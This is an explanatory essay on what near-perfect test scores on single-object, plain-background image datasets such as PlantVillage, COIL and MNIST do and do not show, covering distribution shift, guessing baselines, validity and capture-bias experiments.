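# What high test accuracy on plain, single-object images shows about an image classifier

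## Datasets of single objects on plain backgrounds, and what a test score estimates

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9 or the name of a plant disease. Researchers usually measure its quality by test accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly in a set not used to train it. Many widely used test sets contain photographs of one centred object against a plain background, and classifiers commonly score 99% or higher on them.

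*Lightweight frequency-aware hybrid vision transformer for fine-grained plant disease recognition* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaf-disease classifier small enough to run on a phone. On PlantVillage, a public collection of leaf photographs, it identified both the crop and the disease correctly in 99.82% of the test pictures. The five competing designs trained alongside it scored between 99.12% and 99.81%. Ten years earlier, *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé, 2016) had already reported 99.35% on the same collection.

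The test score of such a classifier supports only a narrow claim, whose exact wording depends on how the test pictures were produced. It doesn't show that the program recognises leaf diseases, or that an app built on it would be right about 998 times in 1,000 when a grower points a phone at a plant. Mohanty and colleagues already had reason to doubt the second conclusion, since their own approach got only 31.4% of a small set of online photographs right.

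### Training, testing and accuracy

Li and colleagues' classifier has about 4.1 million adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers so that the program's answers for labelled pictures move closer to the labels. A program with that many numbers might do well on its training pictures by memorising them, which would not help it classify a new leaf. Developers therefore train the classifier on one group of labelled pictures, the training set, and score the finished classifier on another, the held-out test set, which they put aside before training starts. Li and colleagues divided PlantVillage at random, class by class, into 38,014 pictures for training, 8,146 for decisions during development and 8,145 for the final test. The classifier scored 99.82% on the final test, getting about 15 pictures wrong.

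As a further check for memorisation, Mohanty and colleagues trained one network on only a fifth of PlantVillage, roughly 10,900 pictures, and tested it on the other four fifths. It still scored 98.21%, which is hard to explain if the network had only memorised particular pictures. But the test pictures also came from PlantVillage, so the score doesn't show how well the network would do on pictures from elsewhere.

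To see why that matters, it helps to write the score down. Let P stand for a distribution, meaning a population of images together with how often each kind turns up in it. Let x be a picture, y its correct label and f(x) the label that the classifier f returns. Then:

accuracy of f under P = probability that f(x) = y, for a random draw of (x, y) from P

Nobody has the whole population, so a developer estimates this probability with the fraction of a sample of n test pictures that f labels correctly. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace this approach to the early days of modern statistics, when statisticians began to model populations as probability distributions and to ask what they could learn about a population from a random draw. The practice of testing learning programs on shared benchmark datasets began much later, in the 1980s.

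The estimate can be precise. For an error rate ν on n independent test pictures, the textbook 95% margin is about 2 × √(ν(1 − ν)/n), the formula Yadav and Bottou (2019) use for handwritten digits in *Cold Case*. For 15 errors in 8,145 pictures, the margin is roughly 0.1 percentage points. If the test pictures are independent draws from P, the true accuracy under P is very probably between about 99.7% and 99.9%. Several pictures of the same leaf are not quite independent, however.

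All of this concerns P. Now let Q be another distribution, for instance the photographs that growers will actually take. The same classifier has an accuracy under Q too, but a sample from P does not estimate it, however large the sample. Suppose that one grower's photograph in five looks just like a PlantVillage picture and the other four do not. Then:

accuracy under Q = 0.2 × (accuracy under P) + 0.8 × (accuracy on the rest)

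Even if accuracy under P is exactly 99.8%, accuracy under Q can be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%, so the test rules out about a fifth of the possible range. Testing on another hundred thousand pictures from P would shrink the 0.1-point margin on accuracy under P but would not narrow the range for Q. Researchers call a difference between P and Q a distribution shift.

A developer who quotes a test score should therefore be able to describe P. Developers can easily forget this when they split a collection at random, because the test pictures then resemble the training pictures whatever the collection contains.

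### The collections

We call a collection near-uniform if almost every picture in it shows one centred object on a plain background under similar capture conditions. Researchers have produced such collections in several ways, and we can infer much about P in each case from the details.

Two of the oldest such datasets, COIL-20 and COIL-100, come from Columbia University, where Sameer Nene, Shree Nayar and Hiroshi Murase documented them in technical reports in February 1996. For COIL-100, they placed each object on a motorised turntable against a black background and photographed it with a fixed colour camera every 5 degrees, for 72 views per object. They photographed 20 objects the same way for COIL-20, and in its processed version they discarded the background and cropped each picture to the smallest square that holds the object. TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, still distributes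 COIL-100, but Columbia did not keep the raw photographs for that dataset.

In COIL, each individual object is its own class. A program that recognises a cup has matched it to other views of the same cup, and the class contains no second cup to test the program on.

Mobahi, Collobert and Weston (2009), in *Deep Learning from Temporal Coherence in Video*, used COIL-100 as their main test and also filmed 60 toy animals, including horses, ducks, deer and rabbits. The turntable made 4 revolutions a minute and the camera recorded 24 frames a second, or one frame per degree of rotation. They kept one frame every 5 degrees, which gives each toy 72 poses, as in COIL-100. They made the film as unlabelled training data, to teach a network that neighbouring frames usually show the same object. Later researchers used it as a recognition benchmark called NEC Animals, with each toy as a class. Model and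 Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, point out that the NEC Animals images keep their standardised background, whereas the COIL images have had theirs removed.

Fruits-360 uses a motor shaft instead of a turntable. Oltean (2025), in *Fruits-360 dataset*, describes fixing a fruit or vegetable to a shaft that turns three times a minute, putting white paper behind it, and filming it with a webcam for 20 seconds, one full revolution. Uneven light kept the paper from looking uniformly white, so Oltean wrote a program to replace the background. The program starts at the edges of the frame and works inwards, marking every pixel whose colour is close enough to that of a marked neighbour, then fills the marked area with white. Oltean set the colour threshold for each film by trial and error. All the produce came from Oltean's garden in Cugir, Romania, or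 from nearby shops.

Hughes and Salathé (2015) introduced PlantVillage in *An open access repository of images on plant health*, with the aim of diagnosing plant diseases by mobile phone. Noyan (2022) reports in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* that the photographers removed leaves from the plant, placed them against a grey or black background and photographed them outdoors, on sunny or cloudy days, with a single digital camera. Li and colleagues add that the photographers typically took several pictures of the same leaf while turning it, and photographed large leaves in sections. Experts had diagnosed the diseased leaves, which generally had obvious symptoms.

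So P here is roughly photographs, taken with one camera, of a single detached leaf lying face up on a plain sheet, with visible symptoms if it is diseased. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledged this limit and noted that many diseases show elsewhere as well as on the upper side of a leaf, or do not show there at all. A grower's photograph of a stem is outside P. PlantVillage is not unusual among plant-disease datasets. Hilal, Sofi and Goel (2026) find in *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* that a substantial portion of those from the past decade come from laboratories, with uniform backgrounds and stable light.

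| Collection | Classes | Images | What one class is | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-20 | 20 | 1,440 | one particular object | removed |
| COIL-100 | 100 | 7,200 | one particular object | black |
| NEC Animals | 60 | 4,320 | one particular toy | standard backdrop |
| MNIST | 10 | 70,000 | a handwritten digit | black |
| PlantVillage | 38 | 54,305 | a crop with a given disease, or healthy | grey or black sheet |
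| Fruits-360 (April 2025) | 170 | 115,499 | a fruit, vegetable, nut or seed, often one variety | filled with white |

### How MNIST's makers removed a shift

The history of MNIST, the set of handwritten digits in the table, is the clearest example of a dataset's makers deciding what a score will measure. They started from NIST, a larger handwriting collection. NIST's training set came from 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test set from 500 high school students, whose digits were substantially harder for a machine to read. A classifier trained on the employees' digits and tested on the students' would have faced a distribution shift that lowered its score.

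Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Chris Burges wanted training and test sets with similar distributions, so they mixed digits by the students with digits by the employees. Yadav and Bottou, who reconstructed the procedure 25 years later, describe the steps. The makers divided the students into two groups of 250 and put one group's digits in the new training set and the other's in the new test set, nearly 30,000 in each, so that no student's handwriting appears in both. They then topped up each set to 60,000 with digits by the employees. Finally they cut the test set down to 10,000, about half from students and half from employees. They also scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a frame of 28 by 28.

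Mixing the two groups' digits was a reasonable choice for comparing learning methods, but it removed the effect of differences between students' and Census employees' handwriting from the score. Someone who trains a digit reader on office workers' forms and then uses it in a school will encounter the same shift that NIST's original split measured, and a 99.8% accuracy on MNIST doesn't account for it.

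The single score also averages over two rather different groups of writers. Yadav and Bottou found that the employees' half of the test set contains 4,999 digits by only 48 people, and that these very clean digits contribute little to the total error. If a classifier had an error rate of 1% on the whole test set and all its errors fell among the students' digits, its error rate would be about 2% for students and zero for employees. The gap will be somewhat smaller for real classifiers, but the 1% still depends on the makers' choice to take half the digits from each group.

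### What a program could score by guessing

Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what a program could score while ignoring the pictures. Papers often give this baseline as one divided by the number of classes. For PlantVillage's 38 classes that is 2.6%, the figure that both Mohanty and colleagues and Noyan use. Noyan defines it for a dataset with equally many pictures in each class, but PlantVillage's classes differ greatly in size. *Identification of plant leaf diseases by deep learning based on channel attention* lists 5,507 pictures of orange leaves with huanglongbing (citrus greening) and only 152 of healthy potato leaves. A program that always answered "huanglongbing" would be right about 10% of the time, nearly four times the 2.6% baseline.

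That 10% is the largest-class rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. It is a fairer floor than the rate for uniform guessing, because no strategy that ignores the picture has a higher expected accuracy. Let p_k be the share of test pictures in class k, and suppose a program that ignores the picture answers k with probability q_k. Its expected accuracy is the sum of p_k × q_k over all classes. Uniform guessing sets every q_k to 1/38 and gets 1/38 whatever the class sizes. The sum is greatest when the program always answers with the most common class, and it then equals the largest p_k. In COIL, where every object has exactly 72 views, both floors are 5% for COIL-20 and 1% for COIL-100, as long as the test set keeps the balance.

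Whether the floor is 2.6% or 10% hardly matters for a score of 99.82%, but it matters a lot for low scores, such as those from testing a classifier on unfamiliar photographs or small pieces of a picture. A score of 12% on PlantVillage is more than four times the lower floor but barely above the higher one. The floor also depends on the test set, so a new batch of field photographs with different class proportions needs its own largest-class rate.

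Unequal class sizes can also distort high accuracy scores. Li and colleagues held out 15% of each class, which leaves about 23 healthy potato leaves among their 8,145 test pictures. A classifier that got all of these leaves wrong could still score 99.7%, though theirs made too few errors for this to have happened. Li and colleagues therefore also report recall, the share of each class's pictures that the classifier gets right, averaged so that a class of 23 pictures counts as much as a class of 800. Missing every healthy potato leaf would lower average recall by 2.6 percentage points, whereas it would lower accuracy by only 0.3.

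### Three views of a high score

People disagree about how far the maker of a leaf classifier may draw conclusions beyond P. Some consider a high score on controlled images useful evidence on its own, above all for choosing between methods. Yadav and Bottou support this view with their finding that the ranking of classifiers on MNIST stays broadly reliable even where the error rates are slightly off. Model and Shamir are much more critical, arguing that a program can score highly on such collections by using traces of how the pictures were taken, without recognising the object at all. Others, including Hilal and colleagues, are concerned about the coverage of the data, because a score may be sound for the pictures it is based on even though they represent too few of the conditions a grower will meet.

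## The view that a high score on controlled images is useful evidence

Researchers who defend high scores on controlled images argue that some users take the same kind of pictures as those in the test, and that controlled images allow clean experiments. They also argue that an easy test exposes broken methods, and that a classifier can't score 99% on dozens of classes without learning something about them. They don't usually claim that a classifier with 99% accuracy on PlantVillage will work in a field.

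All four arguments rely on assumptions beyond the score itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) takes this point from the theory of psychological testing. A test result implies a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, and a broader conclusion needs more of them. Here the most important assumptions are about the classifier's intended use.

### Users who take the same kind of picture

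A held-out test can estimate only a classifier's accuracy on more pictures from the same source. Defenders of the view can accept that limit, because some users' pictures do come from that source. A sorting machine photographs every item with one camera under one lamp, and a bank scans its forms on one type of scanner, so the pictures to be classified also have plain backgrounds.

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the best-known early case, a machine for reading bank cheques. It was built around LeNet-5, a neural network with an error rate of about 0.8% on MNIST. The machine finds the places on a cheque where the amount might be, cuts each into candidate characters, scores every candidate with LeNet-5, and picks the best-scoring string that forms a valid amount. If its confidence is too low, it rejects the cheque and a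 person reads it. The bank considered such a machine worth running only if it could read half the cheques with less than 1% errors.

On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new reader got 82% right, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. The previous system had the same error rate but got only 68% right. NCR built the new reader into its cheque-processing machines, and banks across the United States began using it in June 1996. Two years later it was reading millions of cheques a day.

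This success supports the view, but the MNIST score was not what justified the deployment. If LeNet-5 had an independent 99.2% chance of reading each digit correctly, it would read a five-digit amount correctly about 96% of the time (0.992⁵), before counting mistakes in finding the amount or separating its digits. Finding the amount was the hard part on business cheques, which also carry other strings of digits, such as dates and cheque numbers. So LeCun and colleagues trained the network further on characters cut from cheque images, then tested the whole system on cheques. Even that test was fairly small. An error rate of 1% on 646 cheques means six or seven errors, which puts the true rate between about 0.2% and 1.8%.

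A more recent machine sorts flies by sex. Pest controllers sometimes release sterilised male insects, so that wild females mate with them and lay eggs that never hatch. With the spotted-wing drosophila, a fruit pest, they have to remove the females first, because even sterile females damage fruit when they try to lay eggs. *SIT-ia* (de la Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that photographs anaesthetised flies on a plate, with a fixed camera and a ring light, crops out each fly, classifies it, and kills the females with a laser. The network was trained on pictures from the same equipment and scored 98.1% on pictures held out of training. In operation its error rate stayed below 2%, so in this case the test score was a good predictor of accuracy in use.

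An accuracy of 98% may not be good enough. Human experts made one error in 7,000 flies, so an error rate of 2% would be about 140 times theirs, although the machine needs only 71 minutes per 1,000 flies and the experts need 112. All the flies came from one laboratory colony, so the result doesn't show how the machine would do on another strain. Small changes to the set-up can also matter. When de la Vega and colleagues checked how well the software located flies on the plate, they found 49 errors in 9,216 detections, all caused by a stain on the plate.

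Other developers have found a larger gap between test and use. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Postharvest Fruit Grading Technologies and Equipment*, report on a low-cost vision system that scored 99.2% on test pictures of apples and 98.6% on bananas. In live use on real fruit, it scored 96.7% and 93.8%, so the error rate more than quadrupled for both fruits. Using a device with its own optics doesn't guarantee that accuracy in use will match test accuracy either. *Identifying disease vector images in the Americas* describes such a device for identifying mosquitoes. It was 80–93% accurate on 53 species, but its accuracy ranged from 55.3% to 93.6% on data from the United States and Papua New Guinea.

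The argument therefore holds only if the objects photographed in use come from the same population as the test objects, in roughly the same proportions, as well as being photographed with the same camera. *A critical analysis of CellaVision systems in the modern hematology laboratory* (Panozzo, Ramnarain and colleagues, 2025) reviews machines that photograph and label the white blood cells on a slide. In one study, the machine correctly labelled about 96% of neutrophils and lymphocytes, but only 66% of eosinophils and 62% of basophils. A laboratory whose patients had unusually many eosinophils would see lower overall accuracy from the same machine. Laboratory staff review the labels before they release a result.

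The test images also have to keep resembling the images the classifier receives in use. In *Employing Hybrid Image Processing for Grape Sorting*, Wezstein, Stelzl and Heizmann (2026) designed a grape sorter that a winegrower might keep for 20 years. Because grapes look different from one season to the next, they let the grower retrain the classifier on pictures from the machine. A new test on pictures from the machine would be better evidence of how well the classifier handles this year's harvest than the score the machine was sold with.

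### Holding everything fixed except one thing

A chemist who wants to know how temperature affects a reaction keeps the pressure and the ingredients constant. Nene, Nayar and Murase (1996) used similar controls in *Columbia Object Image Library (COIL-100)*, varying only the pose of each object and scaling the pictures to a common size. *Real-time 100 object recognition system*, by the same three researchers, describes the kind of program these images suit. The program learned the appearance of 100 objects within a day, using a computer-controlled turntable, and recognised an object by matching its appearance instead of analysing its geometry.

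With pictures like these, a researcher could train one classifier on views 10 degrees apart and another on views 40 degrees apart, then test both on the views in between. If the second did worse, the wider gaps between its training views would be the reason, because the light, camera and background never changed. Other explanations would be much harder to rule out with photographs from the internet.

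Methodologists call this internal validity, meaning that what the researcher varied caused the difference within the experiment. External validity is whether the finding also holds for other objects, settings or populations. Tight control improves internal validity but often reduces external validity, because the experiment can't show the effect of anything the researcher holds fixed. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes repeated controlled experiments, at the scale that researchers care about, as the traditional way of working in machine learning.

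*Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) introduces MNIST-1D, a computer-generated dataset in which every digit is a row of 40 numbers instead of a picture. A convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns all along the row, scored 94% on it. A fully connected network, which has no built-in preference for local patterns, scored 68%. When Greydanus scrambled the order of the 40 positions, the convolutional network dropped to 56% and the fully connected network stayed at 68%. Only the order had changed, so the convolutional network's advantage must have come from local order.

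Greydanus also used MNIST-1D to develop a new activation function, the formula that each unit in a network applies to its input. It clearly outperformed the standard functions on MNIST-1D. That result was sound, but the advantage didn't carry over to networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where the new function ranked in the middle.

This argument supports a 99% score on COIL less than it may seem to, because control helps when one factor is varied and the results are compared, and a single score involves no such comparison. Even a proper comparison requires assuming that the factor under study works in much the same way in use, when the other factors are no longer fixed. A cup on a black background shows its full outline at every angle, but in a sink full of dishes, the same turn might put the handle behind a plate. COIL's images leave out clutter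 by design, so they can't show how pose and clutter combine.

### Failing an easy test

Greydanus calls MNIST the fruit fly of deep learning. Geneticists learned a great deal about heredity from fruit flies, which are cheap to keep and breed within days. Several of deep learning's standard tools began as MNIST experiments, including dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and Adam, a rule for adjusting the network's weights. Training a strong MNIST classifier takes a few dozen lines of code and less than a minute, so a researcher can find flaws in a new idea almost immediately. *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) makes the same case for small datasets, which let researchers try out models with little computation before scaling up.

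This is a good argument for running the test and taking a failure seriously, but a much weaker one for being impressed by a pass. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there are 1,000 candidate methods and half are sound, meaning they would work in the intended use. Suppose also that 99% of the sound methods pass the easy test, as do 60% of the unsound ones. The pattern doesn't depend on the exact values.

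| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sound methods | 495 | 5 |
| 500 unsound methods | 300 | 200 |
| Share that are sound | 62% | 2% |

Before the test, a method had a 50% chance of being sound. Failing cuts that to about 2%, while passing raises it only to 62%. Bayes' rule shows where the asymmetry comes from:

odds of being sound after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of sound methods ÷ pass rate of unsound methods)

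The ratio here is 0.99 ÷ 0.60, or 1.65. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can be large only if few unsound methods pass. If 90% of them passed, the ratio would be 1.1, and a pass would raise the probability that a method is sound from 50% to about 52%. Passing tests on several similar datasets doesn't help much either. Two fully independent tests with a ratio of 1.65 would raise the probability to 73%, but a method that passes one plain-background test for a bad reason will probably pass the next for the same reason.

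How many unsound methods pass in practice depends partly on the pass mark. Hardt and Recht reproduce the MNIST leaderboard of February 1999, on which a nearest-neighbour method made only 5% errors. Such a method compares a new picture, pixel by pixel, with the stored training pictures and goes by the labels of the closest ones. It would pass at a mark of 90%, although it relies on the makers of MNIST having centred and scaled every digit, and would probably do badly on digits scattered around a page. A mark of 99% would exclude it. But fully connected networks clear 99% on MNIST as well, according to Greydanus, so a pass at that level still doesn't show that a method makes use of the local patterns in a picture. (Ranking the methods that pass is a separate use of MNIST, and a more demanding one.)

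Failures can also mislead if the test removes something that a sound method relies on. Greydanus reports that a human expert read 96% of the ordinary MNIST-1D digits but only about 30% of the scrambled ones, on which the fully connected network still got 68%. The expert's low score on scrambled digits doesn't show that people can't read digits. Similarly, a leaf-disease method that depends on colour might fail on MNIST's grey digits and still be useful on leaves. Failing an easy test is a good reason to reject a method only if the test is a simpler version of the intended task, so that any method able to do the task could also pass the test.

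### Scores far above chance

The remaining argument is based on the number of classes. Picking one of 170 equally common classes takes about 7.4 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that a classifier that is right 98% of the time must get at least 7.1 of those bits from the picture, so it can't be guessing. Defenders conclude that it has learned something about the classes, which is literally true.

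Critics reply that the classifier may be picking up on how the pictures were taken. In Fruits-360, for example, Oltean tuned the background removal separately for every film, so the edge of the cut-out could differ slightly from film to film. The lighting could differ too. If all the pictures of one variety come from a few films, a program could identify the variety by recognising the film.

Adding classes doesn't show whether a classifier recognises fruit or films, because every new class brings its own films. A score of 98% on 170 classes would be very unlikely from guessing, but unsurprising from a program that recognises either one. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1 for these two explanations, so the score hardly favours either. Oltean's procedure makes it possible that the classifier recognises films, but doesn't show that it does. Testing that requires a different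 kind of experiment, such as training a classifier on patches of background alone.

Researchers differ in what they conclude from such scores. Sajid et al. (2025), in *Leveraging VGG-19 for automated fruit classification in smart agriculture*, report 99.65% accuracy on one set of fruit pictures and 97.98% on another derived from Fruits-360. They describe the second set as real-world images with varied backgrounds, varied lighting and partly hidden fruit, and take the second score as a sign that their classifier can handle such conditions. Their description seems inconsistent with Oltean's account of single fruits on a motor shaft, with the background filled in white. *Lightweight CNN and transformer detectors for real-time single-fruit date-variety recognition* draws a more cautious conclusion from near-perfect scores on pictures of one centred fruit. It warns against treating them as evidence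 that its models could handle dust, conveyor backgrounds or several fruits at once.

Developers can also check which parts of an image a classifier relies on. De la Vega and colleagues did this for their fly sorter by covering random parts of a picture 10,000 times and recording the network's confidence in its answer each time. They then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left confidence high, to map the regions that mattered. The maps highlighted the males' wing spots and the females' egg-laying organ, which are the features human experts use. They also highlighted the male abdomen and the female head, which the team hadn't expected. The team mapped only four pictures, but every region they mention is part of the fly.

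This argument helps a user only if the features the classifier learned still correlate with the class in the intended use. On a sorting line, every variety passes under the same lamp and camera in no particular order. A classifier that had learned to tell filming sessions apart could not identify varieties there, however high its test score.

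## The view that the score can be earned without recognising the object

Some researchers think that a high score on plain pictures may come largely from traces of how the photographer took them. They argue that on many such collections a program could get a good share of the labels right using only a piece of blank background, so accuracy alone can't show that a classifier recognises leaves, cups or faces.

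### How a blank background can give away the class

Suppose a photographer has 38 kinds of leaf to photograph. It is convenient to photograph all the leaves of one kind, then all the leaves of the next. As Model and Shamir explain, each class then has its own session, and conditions differ a little between sessions. The light may be dimmer, the camera's sensor may be warmer, or another person may hold the camera and focus it differently. These conditions affect the whole frame, including the background paper. If they stay fairly steady within a session, a program can identify the session, and therefore the class, from any part of the picture.

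A held-out test doesn't catch this, because developers usually split a collection at random after all the pictures have been taken. Pictures from every session then end up in both the training set and the test set, so a rule that recognises sessions works equally well on both.

The differences between sessions can be small. Suppose that blank paper has an average brightness of 100 in pictures of class A and 110 in pictures of class B, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Single pixels vary around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A program looks at one pixel and answers A if it is below 105 and B if it is above. The threshold lies one standard deviation from each average, so the program is right 84% of the time. If it averages four independent pixels instead, the standard deviation of the average falls to 5 ÷ √4 = 2.5. The threshold is now two standard deviations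 away, and the program is right about 98% of the time. For n independent pixels:

accuracy = Φ(half the gap between the averages × √n ÷ standard deviation)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. With a gap of one brightness level, which nobody could see, a single pixel gives only 54% accuracy, but averaging the 400 pixels in a 20 by 20 patch again gives about 98%.

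These figures are optimistic because real pixels are not independent. A cloud darkens all the pixels in a picture together, and averaging can't remove variation that they share. If they shared half of the variance in the first example, even a million pixels would give an accuracy of only about 92%. But a real classifier can combine brightness with colour, sharpness and sensor noise, so the limit on one cue doesn't cap its accuracy.

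### Shortcuts, capture bias and background bias

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call a rule of this kind a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

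A program could have passed the original test using any of at least three rules, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No number of test pictures with the same arrangement would distinguish these rules. The tester needs pictures in which shape no longer goes with position or size, such as a star in a moon's usual place or a moon as large as a star. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because of how it is built.

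They also describe a network that learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that staff placed in the frame, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others.

The token is an example of capture bias, a link between the class and the way people took the pictures. Background bias is a link between the class and the scene behind the object. Cows usually stand on grass, for instance, and some networks fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Cutting out the object removes cues such as the grass, but it doesn't remove a colour cast that fell on a leaf as well as on the paper behind it. Noyan expects little background bias in PlantVillage, since a plain sheet has no natural connection with a disease, but argues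 that capture bias could still be strong. If the photographers changed the sheet between sessions, its colour would reveal the class, but removing the background would also remove this trace of the session.

### Patches too small to show the object

A blank-region test trains and tests a classifier on parts of the pictures that contain no object. If the classifier scores well above chance, those parts must carry information about the class.

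Model and Shamir ran a slightly looser version on nine collections. They cut a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from the centre of every picture, too small for a person to recognise the object. For each COIL object, they trained on patches from 60 views and tested on patches from the other 12. They repeated every experiment 20 times with new random splits. Their program computed 2,885 numbers for each patch, describing properties such as texture, edges and brightness. It discarded the 85% that separated the training classes least well and used the rest to compare each test patch with the training patches.

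| Collection | Source of the pictures | Uniform guessing | Accuracy on patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-100 | controlled | 1% | 70.6% |
| COIL-20 | controlled | 5% | 81.1% |
| NEC Animals | controlled | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Fifteen Scenes | various | 6.7% | 27.5% |
| MSRCORID | various | 5% | 21.6% |
| Caltech 101 | various | 1% | 4.5% |
| SUN2012 | various | 2.6% | 7.2% |
| PASCAL | various | 5.3% | 7.6% |
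| ImageNet | various | 0.15% | 0.69% |

Model and Shamir conclude that collections made under controlled conditions are more vulnerable to bias. The COIL scores, apparently the best evidence for this, are hard to interpret because the centre of a COIL picture usually shows the surface of the object. Each COIL class is one particular object, so the texture of a cup's glaze is a real property of the class. A program that identifies the cup by its glaze has neither recognised a cup in the ordinary sense nor exploited capture bias. Most test views are also only 5 degrees from a training view, which probably contains nearly the same patch of surface.

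NEC Animals allows a cleaner test, because its pictures still have their backdrop. Model and Shamir took patches from the bottom right corner, where no part of the toy appears and all the pictures look alike to a person. Accuracy was again 33.7%, about 20 times the 1.7% expected from guessing, which is a fair baseline because every toy has the same number of pictures. Accuracy rose to 45.5% with corners of 200 by 200 pixels. If all the pictures of a toy came from a single film, the classifier could have recognised the film.

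The toy itself may also have affected the brightness of the corner. A camera with automatic exposure darkens the whole frame when a white toy is in view, so the cue might also work in a new session. The program would still be using the brightness of the backdrop instead of recognising an animal. The corner test can't show whether the difference in brightness came from the toy or the session.

Model and Shamir then tested whether the patches contained information about the objects that would hold across collections. They used Caltech 101, MSRCORID, SUN2012 and PASCAL, which all contain cars and animals. They trained the program to separate cars from animals using patches from one collection and tested it on patches from another. Within a single collection its accuracy was 62.7% to 72.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Across collections it was 48.4% to 52.1%, so whatever the program had learned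 was specific to the collection. This result doesn't directly apply to COIL, whose classes are individual objects that no other collection contains.

They also found that larger patches raised accuracy less on COIL than on the collections from various sources. They suggest that a small COIL patch already holds most of the capture traces, so a larger one adds little. But a score of 81.1% can rise by at most 18.9 points, which might alone explain the difference.

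The same research group has found similar effects in other fields. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, cite an experiment by Dhar and Shamir in which a convolutional network identified people in Yale Faces B, a set of portraits, from a blank corner of the picture. It was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% for guessing. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis* (2026) extends the work to thirteen public collections of cancer images and again reports above-chance accuracy on background regions.

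### Eight pixels from PlantVillage

Noyan reduced every PlantVillage image to eight pixels, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. He then trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, on 80% of the images and tested it on the other 20%. It identified the crop and disease correctly 49.0% of the time.

He compares this score with the 2.6% expected from uniform guessing. It is also nearly five times the 10.1% that a classifier would get by always answering "huanglongbing", the largest class, so the finding holds against this higher baseline too.

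The eight pixels may not all be background. PlantVillage's photographers shot large leaves in sections, and a section may well reach the edge of the frame. Leaf pixels there could help a program identify a few crops, but they probably don't account for a score of 49% on 38 classes.

As a control, Noyan applied the same procedure to MNIST and got 11.7%. About 11% of MNIST digits are ones, so the forest did hardly better than a program that always answers "one". This shows that the procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself. But it is an easy control, because MNIST's makers centred every digit in a black frame, so the edge pixels are almost always black. A harder control would be a set of leaf photographs taken in random order with one camera.

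The cue behind the 49.0% could be in the light, which also falls on the leaf, or in the sheet, which a developer can cut away. Noyan tried to find out which by measuring blur, which depends on the camera's focus and should affect leaf and sheet alike. He measured the blur of each whole picture, the leaf alone and the background alone, and trained a separate random forest on each of the three measurements.

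| What the forest received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight border pixels | 49.0% |
| Blur of the whole picture | 11.7% |
| Blur of the background alone | 10.8% |
| Blur of the leaf alone | 10.0% |
| *Always answering "huanglongbing"* | *10.1%* |
| *Uniform guessing* | *2.6%* |

Noyan concludes that removing the background leaves a similar amount of bias, because all three blur scores are about four times 2.6%. The scores look much weaker against the largest-class rate, which a classifier would get by always answering "huanglongbing". The score for the leaf alone is no better than that rate. The margin of error on some 10,900 test pictures is about 0.6 percentage points, so the background score is barely above the rate, and the whole-picture score is only 1.6 points above it.

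Noyan's reading is partly defensible. A random forest with default settings keeps splitting until it has separated the training pictures, so given only a meaningless number, it would tend to guess each class about as often as the class occurs, rather than always guessing the most common one. For PlantVillage's class sizes, such guesses would be right about 5% of the time. The forest scored twice that, so blur may well carry some information about the class. But for the leaf alone, this information could come from the leaf, because measures of blur respond to fine detail, and a leaf covered in small spots has more of it than a smooth one.

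The blur scores therefore don't show that the bias remains after a developer removes the background. Some of it plausibly does, because any difference in lighting between sessions would affect the leaf too.

### Scrambled and filtered pictures

Blank-region tests can't be used on pictures that have no blank region, such as a microscope image that shows tissue from edge to edge. In *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024) looked for tests that work on whole pictures. He altered the pictures to damage the visible object, then trained a new network on them to see how well it did. He used VGG16, a standard convolutional network, and six collections. Imagenette, which contains ten ImageNet classes, and Natural Images came from many sources. COIL-20, Yale Faces and a set of lung CT scans came from controlled settings, and Caltech 20 was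 a mixture of both.

For tile scrambling, he cut each picture into square tiles and shuffled them. With tiles of one pixel, the result looks like noise. With tiles of 32 pixels, a person can sometimes guess the object.

The other tests apply a mathematical transform or filter to the picture:

- The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, and each point of the new image gives the strength of one wave.
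- Wavelet transforms also separate coarse from fine detail but keep track of where in the picture the detail is.
- A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes noise and mostly preserves edges.

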